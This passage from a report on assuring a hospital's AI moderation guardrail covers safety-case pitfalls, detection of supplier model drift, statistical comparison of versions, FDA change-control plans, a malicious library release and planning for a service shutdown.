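| Patients | Adults | Adults and a new clinic for teenagers | The hospital needs a sample of teenagers' messages |

Any of these three mismatches is enough to reopen the claim. Step 5 matters because a file can match the approved settings while nobody reads the queue. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

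### Signs of an empty file

The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Yet 40% of the risks in it were still open or inadequately controlled when officials signed it off, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave's criticisms, and a list of common traps that he takes from the safety researcher Tim Kelly, suggest what to look for in a guardrail's file:

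- Certificates stand in for results, such as a SOC 2 report offered as evidence of recall.
- The file gives a recall figure without the counts, version or threshold.
- A summary states that the hospital has controlled all hazards, but the hazard table still has open entries.
- The file excuses a failure instead of dealing with it, for example by pointing out that few patients write in Polish.
- It contains no failed tests and no doubts.
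- The nurses have never seen it, or nobody has opened it since the launch.

These show that the file, however long, gives the hospital no good reason to believe the component is fit, though none of them proves that it is unfit.

### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the safety case method itself because people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they can nearly always find some. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research showing that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

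Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the method and work on safety cases at the University of York, but in *Safety Cases* they call the objection credible and the evidence for the method's value poor. They add that hardly anyone has measured whether other safety activities work either.

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. Wilkinson, who helped develop the British and Australian safety regimes for offshore oil, relies on a strong regulator to challenge each case. That is reasonable for an oil platform, but a hospital that builds its own assistant may have no regulator reading its file.

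*Assurance 2.0* (2020) offers a remedy the hospital can apply itself. Because outside reviewers tend to arrive late, the team should search for defeaters from the start and write counter-cases, which argue that a claim is false. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, this search can suffer from the same bias and become superficial. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he would rename them "risk cases" to remind their writers that the job is to manage risk.

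These replies suggest ways to reduce the bias but give little evidence of how well they work. For the performance claim, the hospital is better protected against bias because it wrote the pass rule before the test. The product team wanted version 2.1 to pass, but the version failed under that rule with 4 misses. The hospital has no numerical pass rule for the claims that nurses will cope at night or that the supplier will give notice of changes. For those, it should ask someone outside the product team to write the best case for rejecting the service, and require the team to answer it in the file.

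## Controlling changes after the component is accepted

Suppose version 2.1 of the moderation service, backed up by the Polish readers, passes its second test and the medical director extends the acceptance to a year. The results remain valid only while the service handles messages as it did in the test. If the supplier hosts the model, the supplier can change how the service handles messages without touching anything at the hospital.

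*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the supplier changes how it runs, for example by altering a default setting or moving it to other hardware. In product drift, the supplier replaces or withdraws the model behind the name, or redirects requests to another model. Changelogs usually give a date for product drift but rarely for version drift, so customers have to detect version drift themselves.

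### The same model a year later

Facchini tested general language models for bias. Each model was given a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, and was asked whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent 248,400 requests to models from five companies, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Given exactly the same prompts, it offered more money to founders from elite universities in both 2025 and 2026, but the effect was about a fifth smaller in 2026, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). No single effect's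 change passed the strictest test, so the evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for any particular one.

The cause is unclear from the responses. OpenAI might have changed how it ran the model or served a different model under the same name, and the 2025 records don't show which model answered. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change. A single check soon after acceptance could therefore reassure the hospital too early.

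Logging the model's name isn't enough either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave noticeably different results in September and October 2026, though every response carried the same name. Facchini reran each model only once, so can't say whether this was a real change or ordinary variation between runs.

A replacement model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. When DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders, it gave elite founders about €30,000 more than others. Its successor reduced that difference to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates between the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. The hospital should therefore compare versions of the moderation service within each language as well as overall.

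### How much notice suppliers give

Facchini also read the public documents and terms of six companies in October 2026: the five developers and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model.

| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months before the shutdown of GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months before it retired Mistral Large 2411 |
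| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Published only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months before the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In both cases where Facchini could compare the stated notice period with the actual one, the company gave half the notice it had stated. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. The stated periods appear in documentation, which a company can rewrite at any time.

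A customer can easily miss a model replacement. Since October 8, 2026, for example, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed the change in its changelog, but the old name still works, so a customer's program keeps running without an error.

Three months would just cover the 90 days the hospital wants in its contract. Two or three weeks would be too short for a new acceptance test.

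These findings have limits. Facchini studied general models on one task, not guardrails, and companies may promise more in negotiated contracts. One person coded the documents with help from a language model, and nobody repeated the coding. The lack of a repeat matters little for a notice period, which anyone can look up, but it matters more for the conclusion that no contract guarantees stability.

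### Guardrails that have changed

*Moderation*, OpenAI's current guide to its moderation service, says that policies relying on the service's scores "may need recalibration over time" because OpenAI continuously upgrades the service. The guide's sample response gives only an undated model name. If live responses do the same, the model name in a hospital's log will not change after an upgrade.

A bundled filter can change in the same way. In the forum post *Updates to content filtering?* (Donoher, 2025), a developer describes a prompt that turned incident reports into structured data. Microsoft's Azure filter flagged it for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time, even with the same report. A few weeks later the prompt passed consistently, though he had not changed the prompt or the settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft has no public changelog for the filter. This is weak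 evidence, since it is a single post and nobody from Microsoft confirmed a change. But a filter that flags the same request only some of the time is hard to monitor, because two runs can differ by chance even if the filter has not changed.

The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. Publishers used it to moderate comments, and researchers used it to measure abuse. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users stay on a fixed version or giving them a changelog. Jigsaw announced updates only in a group, which it said couldn't cover all of them.

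Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Retraining can be justified because slurs and coded language change, but users need to know when it happens.

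Hospital staff would soon notice a change that large, because version 2.1 raises about 800 flags a month and the daily number would fall from 27 to 13. A smaller change could do serious harm without being visible in the total. If recall fell from 98% to 91%, the service would miss 14 more disclosures a month, but the number of flags would fall by less than 2%, which is smaller than the ordinary variation from month to month.

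### A routine for detecting change

The hospital can do most of the work with a fixed set of messages that it sends to the service again and again:

1. Fix whatever can be fixed. Keep the file of a downloaded model, and request a dated version of a hosted one if the supplier offers it.
2. Log the model name returned with each response, and warn an administrator if it changes.
3. Run the fixed set twice on the day of acceptance and store every score. The differences between the two runs show how much the service varies when nothing has changed.
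4. Rerun the whole set every week, and the 200 messages with scores nearest the threshold every day.
5. Have a named person read the supplier's changelog and retirement notices weekly.
6. Run any new version alongside the old one before switching.
7. Keep a tested fallback that doesn't depend on the supplier.

Fixing the version also means fixing everything else that affects the verdict. Some guardrails are language models that follow a written policy, and changing the policy can matter as much as changing the model. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Uber that checks whether a request is within an assistant's intended job. On the paper's benchmark, revising the written list of permitted requests cut the share of bad items the guardrail approved from 9.9% to 4.7%, with the same model. The hospital should therefore store the policy text with the model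 version and retest after every edit.

Comparing scores gives an earlier warning than comparing verdicts. Suppose 300 of the stored scores move by more than 0.01 in one week without any crossing the threshold. No patient has been affected yet, but something in the service has changed. A product that returns only true or false, like Microsoft's Prompt Shields, can't give this warning.

The hospital should compare versions on disclosures that staff found by reading all the mail, rather than on those that nurses handled after a flag, which are easier to collect. The current version caught every flagged disclosure, so a new version could match it on those but never do better, and even an equally good version would probably look worse. The hospital's threshold data and two acceptance tests contain 826 disclosures found by reading all the mail, and clinicians could write another 174 to cover rare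 wordings. Adding 3,000 harmless messages would let the hospital detect a rise in false alarms as well.

A fixed test set becomes less useful over time, because patients start to write differently and the supplier may have trained the component on it. In *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed AI systems, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend testing each update on both a fixed set and fresh material. They also recommend reporting the share of items whose outcome changed and inspecting those items, because a change can be an improvement. They haven't tested the proposal in an experiment, but it is simple to follow.

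### Running the old and new versions together

Uber first ran its guardrail in shadow mode, where it checked live traffic but its verdicts had no effect. The hospital can do the same with a new version of the moderation service if the supplier keeps both the old and new versions available.

Suppose the two versions disagree on 600 of the month's 100,000 messages. A trained reader who spends ten seconds on each of these messages can review them all in 100 minutes. Reading only these shows how many more or fewer disclosures the new version would have caught that month, because disclosures that both versions catch or both miss don't affect the difference between the two counts.

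Comparing a new version with the previous one doesn't show how many disclosures both miss, so it can't replace an acceptance test. A series of small declines could also go unnoticed. If each of four new versions had a recall 0.3 percentage points lower than the last, no single comparison would look alarming, but recall would have fallen from 98.7% to 97.5%. So the hospital should also compare each new version with the stored results of the version it first accepted.

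During the trial, the hospital can send a message to the urgent queue if either version flags it. Patients then benefit immediately from any improvements in the new version, and the old version can still catch urgent messages that the new one misses. However, nurses get more false alarms until the trial ends.

### Deciding whether the new version is worse

Suppose the supplier releases version 2.2, and the hospital runs both versions on its 1,000 stored disclosures:

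| | Version 2.2 catches | Version 2.2 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1 catches | 965 | 22 | 987 |
| Version 2.1 misses | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 973 | 27 | 1,000 |

The verdict changed on 30 disclosures. Version 2.2 newly misses 22 and newly catches 8, so recall falls from 98.7% to 97.3%.

An exact sign test shows whether this could easily be luck. If the versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that 30 tosses split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8, in either direction, is

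p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,8)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016,

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 30. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than twice in 100 comparisons, so version 2.2 is probably worse on this kind of message.

The share of changed verdicts alone wouldn't have shown this loss of recall. It would also have been 3% if version 2.2 had newly missed 15 disclosures and newly caught 15 others, which would have left recall unchanged.

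The size of the decline matters more to patients than the p-value. A net loss of 14 in 1,000 means about three more missed disclosures a month at the hospital, with a 95% confidence interval from just under one to five. A small test can miss a real decline. If only 10 verdicts had changed, with 7 newly missed and 3 newly caught, p would be 0.34. That result would be consistent with no decline, but also with one or two more missed disclosures a month. The hospital should decide before testing how large a loss it will accept, and not treat a high p-value as a pass.

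Clinicians should then read the 22 newly missed messages. If most are in Polish, the Polish readers already cover them. If most are very long, version 2.2 may cut off text that version 2.1 processed in full, and the hospital can fix this by splitting long messages. If they are mixed but score just below 0.10, the new model may give lower scores overall, and a lower threshold might restore recall. The hospital would have to check that threshold on fresh messages.

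### How much to test again

A full acceptance test after every small change would take so much reading that staff would start to avoid harmless improvements. The hospital can match the work to what has changed:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A change in the hospital's own code, or a library update with the same model | Fault-injection tests and the fixed set |
| A new threshold, category or policy text | The fixed set, then fresh messages for misses and false alarms |
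| Scores that change under the same model name | Treat it as a new version, ask the supplier, and read a larger sample of unflagged messages meanwhile |
| A new model version or a redirected name | The fixed set, a month alongside the old version if possible, and a full acceptance test |
| A new language or group of patients | An acceptance test on that group's messages |
| A patient harmed after a missed disclosure | An investigation, then tests on similar messages |
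| A new owner or subcontractor | The contract and data-protection checks, and the fixed set |
| A year without any of these | A new random sample, because patients' messages may have changed |

Facchini similarly advises organisations to treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed model identifier as a reason for a new audit rather than a routine IT matter. The person at the hospital who reads the changelog therefore needs the authority to start a retest.

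### Plans that authorise changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a plan for future changes and ask the FDA to authorise them along with the device. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition keeps this structure.

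Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that changes outside the plan, or departures from it, still require one. The FDA would generally treat a device that departs from its plan as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

These terms are a poor fit for changes that a supplier makes on its own initiative. The hospital can't list specific changes without knowing what the supplier will do, or describe how the supplier collects data and retrains the model without seeing that work. The FDA expects the maker to meet its test criteria before introducing a change, but if the hospital uses a model under a "latest" name, a new version reaches patients before the hospital can test it. The maker also has to carry out changes under its own quality system, which doesn't govern the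 supplier's work.

A plan could work if the hospital controls the switch to a new version. The planned change would then be the hospital adopting a new dated version once it has passed certain tests. The FDA might still ask for details of the retraining, and the hospital would need the supplier's help to answer.

A hospital that never applies to the FDA can use the same format for its own rules:

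| Part | The hospital's plan for the moderation service |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | A threshold between 0.07 and 0.12, or a new dated version from the same supplier |
| Tests | The fixed set, then at most 2 misses in 313 fresh disclosures and at most 1,000 false alarms a month |
| Risks | A worse version could leave disclosures unread, so both versions' flags go to nurses during the trial |
| Outside the plan | An undated version, or a new supplier, language or patient group |

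Once the medical director approves the plan, staff can make the listed changes without asking her each time. Any change outside the plan needs a new decision. The FDA also recommends telling users about changes that affect how they use the device. For the hospital, that means telling nurses before a new threshold changes the number of messages in their queue.

### Updating quickly or waiting

If a new version would catch 99% of disclosures and the current one catches 98%, each month of delay in adopting it means two more missed patients. But an untested version may be worse, and it would miss extra patients until someone noticed. Running both versions of the moderation service together avoids most of this dilemma. Delay is more dangerous for the injection detector, because attackers keep finding wordings that an old version misses.

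Updates can also be dangerous in themselves. Guardrails-ai is an open-source library for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), an attacker published the malicious version on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on May 11. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

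An organisation that waited at least a day before installing new releases would have avoided the malicious version. A server that fetched the newest release once a day, at a random time, had about a one in twelve chance of installing the malicious version in those two hours, while one that fetched it every time a developer rebuilt the program, several times an hour, would almost certainly have installed it. According to the advisory, anyone who installed it should treat the computer as compromised and replace every password and key accessible from it.

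Organisations that had never installed version 0.10.1 could still be affected. During the quarantine, they had to download the clean version, 0.10.0, from GitHub instead of PyPI. The maintainers also cancelled all keys for their related online services two days later, so customers who hadn't replaced theirs risked an interruption. A hospital can avoid the download problem by installing only from its own copies of approved releases. It can avoid an interruption to the online services only if somebody reads the supplier's security notices promptly.

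Three waiting times would suit most of the hospital's updates:

- **Ordinary library releases** wait a week, which gives other people time to find malicious code or serious bugs.
- **Fixes for a security flaw that affects the hospital** go in the same day, after staff confirm that the release is genuine and run the automated tests.
- **New model versions** wait until they have passed the tests in the plan.

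Some malicious code stays hidden for longer than the week's wait, so the hospital still has to keep the guardrail isolated from its other systems.

### When the supplier is sold or the service closes

A company that buys the supplier may keep the product's name but replace the model with its own. It may also move patients' messages to other data centres, or offer new terms when the contract is renewed. The hospital should ask whether the approved version will stay available, who will process the messages, and whether the new owner accepts the existing notice clause. If the model and the way it runs stay the same, the test results still apply.

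If a company that acquires the first filter's vendor also owns the hospital's second filter, it may move both products to one model, and the hospital would have to test the two filters together again.

Vendors also shut down services. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective API will stop after December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another service. In its guidance on off-the-shelf software, the FDA warns that a component on sale today may not exist in two years, and asks device makers whether they have a retirement plan.

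The hospital's most valuable asset in that situation is its set of labelled messages, because it can use them with any supplier. Once its contracts allow it to send them the 1,000 stored disclosures, it could screen five replacements in an afternoon. It would then put the best candidate through the acceptance test on fresh messages. Six months is enough time to do this, though three would be tight.

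If the supplier gives only two weeks' notice, the hospital needs a fallback until it has tested a replacement. It can use a downloadable model that it has already tested and keeps on its own computers. If the model's recall is below 98%, the hospital can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Alternatively, staff can read every message. At ten seconds each, 100,000 messages a month take about 278 hours, roughly the work of two full-time readers, though covering nights and weekends would take more people. The hospital should rehearse whichever option it chooses, because a model that nobody has started for a year may not run when needed.

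Before the service closes, the hospital should save all its past scores with their dates, thresholds and model versions. It may need these records years later if a patient brings a claim over a missed disclosure. Hartmann and colleagues give researchers the same advice about Perspective, because nobody will be able to recover or check a score after the shutdown. They have also published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

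The hospital should switch to the replacement while the old service still works, then cancel the old service's keys and get written confirmation that the supplier has deleted patients' messages. It also has to find every program that still calls the old address. The assistant treats a message as unscreened if the call returns an error, so if someone forgets to update the assistant, about 3,300 messages will reach the nurses' urgent queue on the first day.
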